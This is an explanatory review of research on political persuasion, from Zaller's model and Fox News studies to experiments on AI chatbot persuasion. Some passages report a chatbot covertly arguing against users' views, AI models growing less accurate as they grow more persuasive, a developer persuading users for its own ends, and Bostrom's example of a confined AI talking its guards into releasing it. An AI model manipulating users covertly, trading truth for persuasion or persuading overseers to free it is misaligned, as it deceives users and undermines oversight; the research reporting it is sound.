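The best-known model of this process comes from Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). It starts from the idea that people rarely have fixed opinions on specific issues. They carry around a collection of considerations, or reasons to favour one side or the other, and put together an answer when someone asks. *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a teaching summary, sets out the steps:

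1. Receive. The more closely people follow an issue, the more likely they are to come across a message about it and understand it.
2. Accept. People resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict.
3. Sample. When asked for an opinion, people average the considerations that come to mind most easily, which tend to be recent ones.

Zaller's earlier article, *Information, Values, and Opinion* (1991), extended the first two steps from a single message to two opposing flows of messages. Suppose, for example, that a city is deciding whether to build an airport, and a voter has two considerations in favour and two against. For simplicity, assume she answers with whichever comes to mind first rather than averaging several. She then has a 50 percent chance of supporting the airport.

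The airport's backers send her ten messages. She receives half of them and accepts 40 percent of those, so she gains 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2 considerations in favour. If the opponents say nothing, four of her six considerations now favour the airport. If the opponents also send ten messages and she treats them the same way, she has four on each side:

backers only: 4 ÷ 6 = 67 percent chance of support

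both sides: 4 ÷ 8 = 50 percent chance of support

Suppose researchers test one extra message from the backers while both campaigns are running. If she accepts it, five of her nine considerations favour the airport, and her chance of supporting it rises to 56 percent. But she accepts only one message in five, so the average effect is about 1.1 points. Silencing the opponents would have raised her chance of support by 17 points, but an experiment with one extra message would not measure that effect.

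The model also implies that a one-sided campaign should have its largest effect on people with a moderate interest in politics, who hear a good deal of it but don't always recognise which side it comes from. The voter in the example gains two new considerations. A voter who follows politics closely and dislikes the airport might receive nine of the backers' ten messages but accept only a tenth of those, for a gain of 0.9. Someone who ignores politics might receive one message and accept it 80 percent of the time, for a gain of 0.8.

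Twenty years later, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) defended the model but thought the book had exaggerated how far political leaders shape opinion. Leaders often don't try to change some attitudes, such as hatred of taxes. Zaller was also troubled by Gabriel Lenz's finding that the positions partisans adopt from their leaders have little effect on how they vote. The model may therefore be a better guide to survey answers than to elections.

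### Experiments with competing frames

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasises one consideration over others. For example, a newspaper can present an extremist group's rally as a question of free speech or of public safety. In 2007 the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman published experiments on opinions about such a rally and about limits on urban growth. They varied whether participants saw frames from one side or both, how often each frame appeared and how strong it was.

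The quality of a frame mattered more than how often it was repeated. Competition between frames changed their effects but did not remove them. Kalla and Broockman quote a stronger conclusion from Druckman's earlier work, that hearing both sides will "limit and often eliminate" framing effects. Both conclusions can be true if equally strong arguments cancel out and unequal ones do not. In that case, hearing an opposing message protects people only if it is about as strong as the original.

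These experiments ensured that participants read what the researchers gave them. In ordinary life, people choose their sources, and the two sides rarely get equal attention.

### Fox News

Ordinary news usually carries something from both sides. Bartels estimated that, in the 1980 presidential campaign, watching the most network news rather than the least shifted feelings towards the candidates by about three points on average on a 100-point scale, and judgments of their competence by about six points. Views only occasionally moved strongly in one direction.

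Fox News, which Rupert Murdoch launched in October 1996, was well to the right of the main networks. Local cable companies added it at different times, depending partly on when each reached a deal with the channel. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared 9,256 towns with cable, about a fifth of which had Fox News by 2000. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in towns without it. There had been no such difference between these towns in earlier elections.

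Most people in those towns did not watch the channel, so the effect on viewers must have been larger. If anyone who had tuned in during the past week counts as a viewer, Fox News persuaded 3 to 8 percent of its non-Republican audience. If only people who watched for at least half an hour count, the range is 11 to 28 percent. Some of the gain came from higher turnout, especially among conservatives in Democratic districts.

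Fox News had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels. Competing sources may have weakened its message, or the extra channels may simply have drawn viewers away. The effect did not shrink between 2000 and 2004, which suggests that viewers had not learned to discount the channel's slant.

Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40 percent of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as having no Fox News on cable did have it. With better records, the earlier method gives an effect of 0.26 to 0.36 points in 2000. Martin and Yurukoglu then compared towns where Fox News had different channel numbers, a method that also works for later years, when almost every cable system carried the channel. People watch a channel more if it has a low number, and Fox News got its number in each town largely by accident. Where the number led people to watch an extra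 2.5 minutes a week, they became 0.3 points more likely to vote Republican. The same extra viewing of MSNBC, a rival channel that later moved to the left, had no clear effect.

They also built a statistical model of viewing and voting to estimate how much the channels could have mattered nationally.

| Election | Republican vote share without Fox News on cable (change in points) | Largest swing open to one owner of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC (points) |
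|---|---|---|
| 2000 | −0.5 | 4.7 |
| 2004 | −3.6 | 21.2 |
| 2008 | −6.3 | 28.9 |

The figures in the middle column grow mainly because the channel's audience roughly doubled, and partly because the channel moved further to the right. The last column is the difference between an owner who did everything possible for the Republicans and one who did everything possible for the Democrats. An owner who started from neutral coverage could achieve only part of that difference.

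Martin and Yurukoglu call the last column a worst case, because a real owner would lose money by driving away moderate viewers. The model also covers only cable news, so it leaves out any response from newspapers, broadcast networks or the internet. And it extrapolates from small differences in viewing to a situation nobody has observed, in which all three channels push the same way. The figures are a reason to worry about concentrated ownership, but the 29-point effect is a prediction that hasn't been tested.

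Later work supports a substantial effect over time without relying on this scenario. Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2021) found that a one-standard-deviation difference in the channel's position raised the Republican vote by at least half a point in recent elections for president, Congress and governor. The effect grew from 2004 to 2016 and then levelled off. *From viewers to voters* (2024), the published version, reports that Fox News also moved Americans' party loyalties to the right. Ordinary campaign messages fail to do this, which suggests that years of slanted coverage can change party loyalties in a way that a few weeks of campaigning cannot.

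### A month of the other side

In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) studied what happens when people who have mostly heard one side start to hear the other. They used data from internet-connected televisions to identify households that watched a lot of Fox News and little CNN or MSNBC. They found 763 people in these households who were willing to watch CNN for money, and randomly chose some of them to receive $15 an hour. Those chosen watched a median of seven hours a week for four weeks in September 2020. To get paid, they had to pass quizzes about the programmes, and on average they answered 12.4 out of 15 questions correctly.

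CNN had given much more time to the pandemic, while Fox News had concentrated on race and protests. In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Broockman and Kalla call this "partisan coverage filtering", meaning that each channel leaves out news that would embarrass its own side. Viewers who switched came to see the pandemic as more important than the harm done by protests. They were also less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes, or that Fox News would report it if Trump did something bad.

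Their feelings about Trump cooled by three points on a 100-point scale, but there was no detectable effect on how they voted. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that their party loyalty and their attitudes on race, climate change and policing didn't change either.

A rough calculation suggests that this null result on votes is compatible with the studies of Fox News. An extra 2.5 minutes of Fox News a week, or almost nine hours over a four-year election cycle, was associated with a gain of 0.3 points. At the same rate, the roughly 28 hours that the CNN viewers watched would have moved their votes by about one point, which a trial of 763 people could easily miss. The participants were also overwhelmingly Trump supporters in the last weeks of a campaign, so they were probably harder to persuade than most people. On the other hand, people who agree to watch CNN for money may be more open-minded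 than other Fox News viewers.

The trial shows that one-sided news affects what people believe about current events, and that these beliefs can change within a month. People who have heard one side for years may have formed loyalties that do not change in a month.

### Uncensored news in China

An American who watches only Fox News can change the channel, but an authoritarian government can make it much harder for people to hear another side. Martin and Yurukoglu cite a study of Russia in 1999, where people who could watch an independent news channel voted more for opposition parties.

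In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave a random group of students in Beijing free software for getting around China's internet censorship and followed 1,800 students for 18 months. Access alone had very little effect. Nearly half of the students who received the software never used it, and almost none of those who did use it spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

Some students also earned small payments for four months by answering questions about reports on those sites. Their interest lasted after the payments stopped. According to the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), these students spent an average of nine minutes reading the *New York Times* during the fiftieth anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, which Chinese media hardly covered, while students with access alone spent about two minutes. By the end of the experiment,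 about 23 percent of the newly exposed students were paying for access themselves.

The foreign news made students more sceptical of the government, more pessimistic about the economy and more likely to plan to study abroad, but no more likely to plan to protest. On Chen and Yang's ranking, which combines all the measures, access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th. If the answers follow a bell curve, that is about 0.2 standard deviations, or twice the immediate effect of a typical persuasive message on policy opinions in Coppock's book. The effect lasted to the end of the experiment, long after the payments had stopped, though by then many students had become regular readers and were still seeing the foreign news.

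A student whose roommate had read about a censored event was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculate that this effect is too small for the news to spread to everyone, even if many more students had access. If every student had received both access and encouragement, enough would have started reading to inform the whole student population. The students came from elite universities, so the result may not hold for the rest of the country.

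Censorship works partly because people don't look for news they have never learned to value. A government or company that wants people to hear one side does not need to block every alternative if few people look for one.

### One-sided persuasion today

The most obvious way to give people only one side is to control a popular channel, and AI assistants could become one, but people still have to encounter the message. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on universal basic income for eight weeks. It moved them by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation, because the subject seldom came up. A company could have its assistant raise the subject more often, but users would then be more likely to notice and object, and opponents would have a message to rebut.

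A debate can also be one-sided because nobody bothers to reply. This is most likely on issues and in races that get little attention, where voters also lack the party cues that would help them resist persuasion. Campaign contact and advertising have larger effects in such contests. But the advantage may not last, because a visible attempt to win an important decision gives the losing side a reason to respond. Campaigns usually do respond when their opponents advertise more than they do.

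A large gap in AI capability could have a similar effect even if both sides have the same access to voters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes this as a problem whenever rival parties compete to persuade the same people about a decision. In its four experiments, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations, AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans who had strong incentives to win. But the more persuasive side won't necessarily win over someone who hears both sides.

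The airport example gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose the backers use an AI system whose messages the voter accepts twice as often, 80 percent of the time instead of 40. She then gains four considerations in favour and, if the opponents still send their ten messages, two against:

better messages, opponents reply: 6 ÷ 10 = 60 percent chance of support

better messages, opponents silent: 6 ÷ 8 = 75 percent chance of support

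With equally good messages on both sides, the chance was 50 percent. Doubling the quality of the backers' messages raises it by ten percentage points against an active opponent, and silencing the opponent adds another fifteen. If the opponents get an equally good system, the chance returns to 50 percent. They could also send more messages, which would help them in this model, but Chong and Druckman's results suggest that repeating a weak argument is a poor substitute for making a strong one.

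These numbers depend on the assumption that the voter judges each message separately. In a real contest, a good reply might make her reconsider an argument she had accepted, or the first AI system might prepare her to reject whatever the second one argues. Researchers could test this by having the same people talk to an AI system on each side, varying how capable each system is and which one speaks first, and measuring opinions again some weeks later.

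## Is the limit in the voters or in the messages?

Campaign messages may change few votes because voters are hard to move, or because nobody has yet found the right messages. Good evidence supports both explanations. In a presidential race, the best of a thousand ordinary advertisements would probably have little more than twice the effect of an average one, and tailoring single messages to their readers has added little. But these results come from familiar kinds of message, and a new kind might work much better.

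### The case for a limit in the voters

In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay (2025) discuss why AI apparently did not manipulate voters on the huge scale that many commentators had expected in the elections of 2023 and 2024. They argue that people come to an election with loyalties and experiences that long predate the campaign. Voters notice few political messages, because each one competes with entertainment as well as with the other side's messages. They also judge a message by its source, so a poor phone video shared by the BBC will have more influence than a sharp one from a stranger. AI can make the stranger's video look better without improving the stranger's reputation.

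The point about sources draws heavily on the work of the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are far less gullible than most people assume. Simon and Altay cite Mercier for the claim that mass persuasion mostly fails when it goes against people's incentives, preferences or values. They also cite a meta-analysis covering 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that participants were good at spotting false news and erred mainly by doubting true news.

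Perhaps the best evidence for this view is how much time and money people have spent looking for better messages. The 2024 U.S. election cycle cost more than $15 billion. Companies have been advertising for much longer than one election cycle, yet raising a brand's advertising budget by 1 percent typically raises its sales by only about 0.1 percent. If much better messages were easy to find, someone would probably have found them. However, the sales figure measures the effect of spending more on advertising, not the effect of the best possible advertisement.

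Simon and Altay think people's beliefs can change. When Queen Elizabeth II died, people accepted it almost at once because sources they trusted all reported it. A campaign seldom has news that clear, and its opponents will usually dispute what it has. But if the limit on persuasion depends partly on trust, it can change as trust does. In one survey of several countries, 27 percent of people trusted generative AI for news and political information, and 7 percent used it for that. Simon and Altay expect trust to grow as the systems become more accurate. Even so, they call the effects of political messages "small and likely to remain so in the future".

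### The case for a limit in the messages

In October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a post that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. Two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he recalled someone's warning about people who think propaganda doesn't work on them: "They just haven't found the right thing for you yet." By then, he was more worried that one model talking to the whole world might subtly convince people of something without anyone intending it. The interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

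In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists social manipulation among the abilities that could help a very capable AI system gain power. One of his examples is a confined system persuading its guards to let it out. But a system could be very good at persuading a few people without being able to win a general election.

Neither Altman's remarks nor Bostrom's argument is evidence about voters. A better reason to doubt that voters set the limit is that the experiments tested so few messages. People wrote nearly all of them, and campaigns had the time and money to produce only a handful of versions. Simon and Altay report that American strategists often follow gut feeling over their own data, and that most Democratic teams in 2024 used AI only for chores such as drafting emails. They take this as a reason to expect campaigns to adopt AI slowly. It also suggests that campaigns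 have not come close to the best messages available.

Recent results support that suspicion, at least for opinions on issues. In 2025, Joshua Kalla and his colleagues found that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. Kalla had also helped produce the estimate of zero effect for campaign contact. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer models were more persuasive than the advertisements, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that AI systems were also more persuasive than highly motivated experts. Before these results, Simon and Altay had written that language models were not necessarily better than the best existing messages.

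### What a campaign's effect consists of

Most research on AI persuasion measures what happens after someone has read a message. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that a campaign must first get people to read it, which corresponds to the "receive" step in Zaller's model. Adding what happens afterward gives five factors:

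effect on all voters = share reached × share paying attention × shift per exposure × share of the shift that lasts × share left after competing messages

Suppose a campaign reaches half of all voters once and 40 percent of those pay attention. The message raises the candidate's support by two points among them, 30 percent of that shift lasts until election day, and competing messages remove half of what is left. Then:

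0.5 × 0.4 × 2 points × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06 points

Four of the factors are shares, so they cannot exceed one. If the campaign reached everyone, held their attention and lost nothing to forgetting or to its opponent, it would gain two points. To gain more, it would need repeated exposure or a more persuasive message. Altman disagrees with Simon and Altay partly about how large the shift per exposure can become. But in this example the four shares remove 97 percent of the possible effect, so an AI system could make a campaign much more effective without writing a better argument than people do.

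AI makes messages cheaper to write, but it doesn't make advertising space cheaper or give voters more time. But a company with a popular assistant already has an audience. Altman said in October 2025 that about a tenth of the world was using ChatGPT each week. Simon and Altay note that no AI company had said it would let parties deliver personalised messages through its assistant, and that any such plan would meet legal challenges. Those obstacles offer less protection against a developer that wants to persuade people for its own purposes. Even then, users have to raise the right subject, which they seldom did in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

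A conversation requires more attention than an advertisement. In the first of two experiments by Chen and colleagues in 2025, the median participant typed about 100 words to the chatbot, but all the participants were paid. The chatbot's effect didn't last any better than a video's. After five weeks, 57 percent of the chatbot's original effect on opinions about immigration policy remained, compared with 56 percent for a three-minute video of a teacher. AI might still improve persistence by returning to the same person many times, which isn't practical for a canvasser. It could also help a campaign answer its opponent's arguments faster, though the opponent could do the same.

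Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a chatbot could persuade someone for $48 to $74, including the cost of finding an audience, compared with $100 for conventional methods. These figures come from simulations and measure the cost of changing an opinion on a policy, not a vote. They also concluded that conventional campaigns were much easier to expand, because few people will choose to talk politics with a chatbot. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, thinks the important change is that software can hold ordinary conversations with huge numbers of people, not that it is superhumanly persuasive. On that view, AI matters mostly because it could persuade people as effectively as a conversation does while reaching as many of them as an advertisement.

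### The best of a thousand advertisements

If the messages are the problem, some should already work much better than others. The most extensive evidence comes from Swayable, which tests advertisements for campaigns. In 2018 and 2020 it ran 146 survey experiments for Democratic and other left-leaning groups, testing 617 video advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Each person watched either one of the client's advertisements or an unrelated public service video, then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate. Swayable gave researchers the complete archive, so campaigns could not leave out advertisements that failed.

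After allowing for chance, the researchers estimated that the standard deviation of the true effects was about half the average effect, so advertisements 50 percent better or worse than average are common.

These estimates make it possible to work out roughly what a campaign would gain by making many advertisements and running only the best. If the true effects follow a bell curve, then:

expected effect of the best = average + k × standard deviation

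The value of k depends on the number of advertisements. It is 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand.

| Races | Average effect (points) | True standard deviation | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower offices, 2018 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| Lower offices, 2020 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| President, 2020 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

The best of a thousand presidential advertisements would move vote choice by about 1.8 points, just over twice the average. The best of a million would reach only about 2.3 points. (A bell curve may be a poor guide to such rare cases, and 617 advertisements are too few to check.)

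All these figures come from people who answered immediately after watching. If effects at home are smaller by the same proportion for every advertisement, the best of a thousand would still be about twice as effective as the average. Nobody has tested that assumption. Spenkuch and Toniatti found that 22 extra viewings of presidential advertisements per person widened a candidate's margin by half a point. With the best advertisement, the gain would be about 1.1 points, enough to decide a close state but not enough for a candidate who is well behind to win.

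The table's figures also depend on the campaign knowing which advertisement is best. Suppose it tests each one on 7,000 people and earlier preferences explain three-quarters of the variation in their answers. The margin of error for each advertisement would then be about as large as the true differences between them. The top-scoring advertisement would owe part of its result to luck, so its expected effect would be 1.5 points, not 1.8. Even if an AI system could write a thousand scripts in an afternoon, testing them all this way would take seven million people, though a campaign could use fewer by dropping the weakest advertisements early.

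A system that could predict voters' reactions would avoid this problem, and people are bad at predicting them. The researchers tested whether advertisements worked better if they were negative, gave new facts, aroused anger or had any of many other features that academics and consultants consider important. Out of 39 comparisons, only one gave a consistent, significant result in every set of races where the researchers could test it. Pushier advertisements improved opinions of the candidate more than other advertisements did, but they didn't win more votes. Campaigns have therefore been choosing messages with little idea of which work best, which supports the idea that better ones exist. But advertisements in presidential races differed little in their effects, which limits how much those campaigns have lost by choosing badly.

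Changing the race would probably make a bigger difference. The average advertisement for a lower office in 2018 had a larger effect (2.3 points) than the expected best of a thousand presidential advertisements in 2020 (1.8 points). The comparison is rough, because the 2018 figures include some primaries and leave out people who answered "no opinion", an answer more common among those who had not seen a campaign advertisement. But the same company tested the same kind of video in both years, so the skill of the people who made the videos does not easily explain the difference. The difference fits the informational explanation for small effects.

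This is good evidence for a low limit on what a presidential campaign can gain from ordinary videos. It is weak evidence about other formats, because all the estimates come from advertisements that Democratic campaigns chose to make in two election years. Testing another thousand leaflets would not have shown what deep canvassing could do. If a new format has a higher average effect, its best examples could be far above the range in the table.

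### Tailoring the message to the voter

AI could also improve on a single best message by giving each voter a different one. This is an extreme form of microtargeting, in which campaigns use personal data to decide which message each person sees. It can help only if people respond differently to the same message, and Coppock's experiments suggest that most respond in similar ways.

In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues found that targeting beat other strategies, but only on some issues. Co-author David Rand told MIT News that targeting by one attribute gave as much advantage as targeting by several. If so, a campaign would gain little from building detailed profiles of voters.

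For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write the messages. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, such as age, occupation and party. Some then read a 200-word argument tailored to between one and nine of those facts. Others read an argument tailored to the wrong facts or written for a general audience, and a control group read nothing.

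| Message from GPT-4 | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| For a general audience | 6.2 |
| Tailored to the reader | 4.8 |
| Tailored to someone else | 3.1 |

The tailored arguments did no better than the general ones, and the difference between 4.8 and 6.2 could easily be due to chance. Using more facts didn't help either. But arguments tailored to the wrong person did significantly worse than general ones, so tailoring can make a message less persuasive if the data are out of date or the model's guesses about the reader are wrong. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes, writing for a typical Democrat or a typical pensioner rather than the individual. They used the model as it was in July 2023 and expect later systems might do better.

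Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The main contrary result comes from Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, who matched advertisements to people's personalities. They calculate that matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people per 100,000. However, the researchers counted people as persuaded if they rated the advertisement as persuasive, and such ratings rarely predict whether opinions change. People tend to give high ratings to arguments they already agree with.

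### Larger models

A bigger language model might write better arguments for everyone. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* with 24 models, the largest thousands of times the size of the smallest. Each model wrote three arguments on each of ten policy issues, such as border restrictions and veterans' healthcare, for 720 messages in all. In the spring of 2024, 25,982 Americans read one of these messages, a message written by a person, or nothing, and then gave their opinion.

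A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. Larger models did better, but the two largest, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were not significantly more persuasive than some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour). No model was significantly more persuasive than the messages written by people. The larger models' advantage may have come only from writing coherently and keeping to the subject. The two largest already did both every time, so even larger models would gain nothing more from this.

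Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that growth in model size may soon stop making single messages more persuasive. How soon depends on which curve is fitted to the data. In the analysis they planned in advance, persuasion rises by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of model size. Extending that curve from 300 billion to 30 trillion parameters adds 1.26 × ln(100) = 5.8 points, which would double the average effect. A flatter curve, which they chose afterward because it fits better, adds only 1.25 points. The flatter curve is more likely to be right, especially if the two largest models had more than the 300 billion parameters the researchers assumed. But it doesn't fit dramatically better than some of the other curves, and both predictions go far beyond the models they tested.

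After allowing for model size, effects varied more between individual messages (a standard deviation of 3.4 points) than between models (1.0 points). By the formula used for the advertisements, the best of a thousand messages would move opinion by about 17 points. That estimate is probably too high, because the smallest models wrote some nonsense, which widens the spread. Even so, finding a better argument seems to help much more on policy issues than in a presidential race, where both the average effect and the spread are small.

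*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, estimated the ceiling at about 12 points on average across the ten issues. That estimate covers only larger models of the same kind writing one short text, and the researchers thought that models trained to persuade could exceed it. In later experiments with conversations, such training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent and better instructions by as much as 27 percent, while model size and personalisation mattered less. The 24 models in the single-message study had not been specially trained to persuade, and they could not answer a reader's objections.

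## Is AI more persuasive than people and advertisements?

AI systems are more persuasive when they can answer a person's objections than when they write a single message. In text conversations about policy, recent systems change opinions more than campaign advertisements do, and more than champion debaters who type their own replies. Their advantage over people seems to come mostly from how much information they can supply in a few minutes. They can also get people to sign petitions and give money. These results concern issues and causes, so they don't establish whether a conversation can change a vote for a candidate.

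### What makes an AI system persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with one of 707 policies on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued for one side, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. People could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes.

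The average conversation raised agreement by about nine points on that scale. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points (41 percent) further than reading a 200-word message from the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52 percent. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear benefit from interaction, but their study was much smaller.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training added 1.6 points (interval 1.1 to 2.1). Among models that companies had refined with their own methods, the gain was only 0.3 points and could have been zero. This later refinement, called post-training, seems to matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably equal in size, differed by 3.5 points, while the researchers would expect a hundredfold increase in computing power to add 3.2.

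They also trained models specifically to persuade. Copying the style of 9,000 successful conversations made no clear difference, but using a second model to choose replies did. The second model had learned from some 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would persuade most. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two open models, which anyone can download. It raised the smaller model's effect from about six points to about nine, matching the older version of GPT-4o. For commercial models the gain averaged only 0.6 points, so the 51 percent improvement in the study's abstract is a best case.

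These results weaken one reason to expect a leading developer to dominate persuasion, because a rival with a much smaller model could get a similar effect. But the rival would still need some help, since the model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants.

### Facts, true and false

The researchers also varied the models' instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Two other instructions did worse than the basic one. One, based on deep canvassing, had the model draw out a person's views before arguing, and the other had it appeal to the person's moral values. Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point, in line with earlier results on tailored messages.

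Conversations with more factual claims changed opinions more. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of agreement. The researchers estimate that the number of claims explains 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tested.

A version of GPT-4o with web search checked 466,769 of the models' claims and judged 81 percent to be accurate. Its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Of the newer GPT-4o's claims, 62 percent were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, given the model, training and instructions, moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. These conversations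 contained 22 claims each, of which six or seven (30 percent) were inaccurate. An average conversation contained about six claims, of which about one (16 percent) was inaccurate.

The falsehoods don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many facts may run out of true ones that help its case. If so, a more knowledgeable system could be both accurate and persuasive. But the audience will not force it to be accurate, since in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

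### AI against advertisements

None of this shows that AI persuades better than people do, and until recently the evidence suggested that it did not. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that appeared by May 2025 and found a difference of only 0.02 standard deviations between the models and people (P = 0.53). Most of the comparisons involved GPT-3 or GPT-4, and in more than half the model wrote a single message.

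One of the seven was the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues. In its first experiment, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved opinions on immigration by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.35 for a three-minute video of a teacher. The second experiment compared a newer Claude model with ordinary campaign advertisements on three issues. The model and the advertisements won over almost the same share of people, but the advertisements moved opinions 0.06 points more on the five-point scale (P = 0.018).

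In a March 2026 study, Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models from four companies, and this time AI was more persuasive than the advertisements. The immigration question was whether people living in the country illegally should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. A conversation with AI raised the share in favour by 20.3 percentage points (standard error 0.9), and a 43-second advertisement raised it by 13.5 points (standard error 1.3). On the minimum wage, the models argued against an increase to $15 an hour and persuaded 13.6 percent of people, while an advertisement persuaded an estimated 5.9 percent.

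The second comparison is weaker because the minimum-wage advertisement failed to load and participants saw a blank page. The researchers instead used the 9.7-point result from their 2025 study, reweighted to match the new participants. Reweighting cut the estimate by about two-fifths, although the two groups differed only slightly. It also halved the standard error, which is odd because reweighting normally makes an estimate less precise. Against the original 9.7 points, AI's lead would be 3.9 points, with an interval from roughly 0.5 to 7.3. AI probably did better on both issues, but its lead on the minimum wage may be half as large as the reweighted result suggests.

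The conversations also took far more time. They could run for more than eight minutes, and the models typically wrote about 600 words, twice as many as in the 2025 study. The immigration advertisement achieved two-thirds of the effect in 43 seconds, so a campaign that pays for every minute of a voter's attention might still choose it.

The choice of model also mattered. In another experiment, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion on the minimum wage by 16.7 points and Grok 4 moved it by 10.7. That 6-point gap is almost as large as the one between AI and the advertisement on immigration.

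### AI against debaters and canvassers

An advertisement can't answer questions, so a conversation with a skilled person is a fairer comparison for AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) covers 18,978 conversations, and three of its four experiments concerned ten British policy issues. On a website, each participant chatted by text with either a person or a model, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a nonpolitical topic.

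The human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to try hard. The researchers ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 people to find talented amateurs. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The study also included 19 professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations.

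| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. Their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which could be chance. The table makes coaching look less useful than it was, because the 4.1 deficit compares the debaters with AI in the same experiment, and measured that way, their deficit before coaching was 6.0. No individual persuader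 was clearly better than the AI. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on the kind of persuader.

The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited its speed and message length. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. In one condition, the AI had to write messages of about 55 words and wait 92 seconds before sending each one. Its lead over the coached debaters was then 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Under similar limits on time and length, the AI argued about as well as some of the best debaters in the world.

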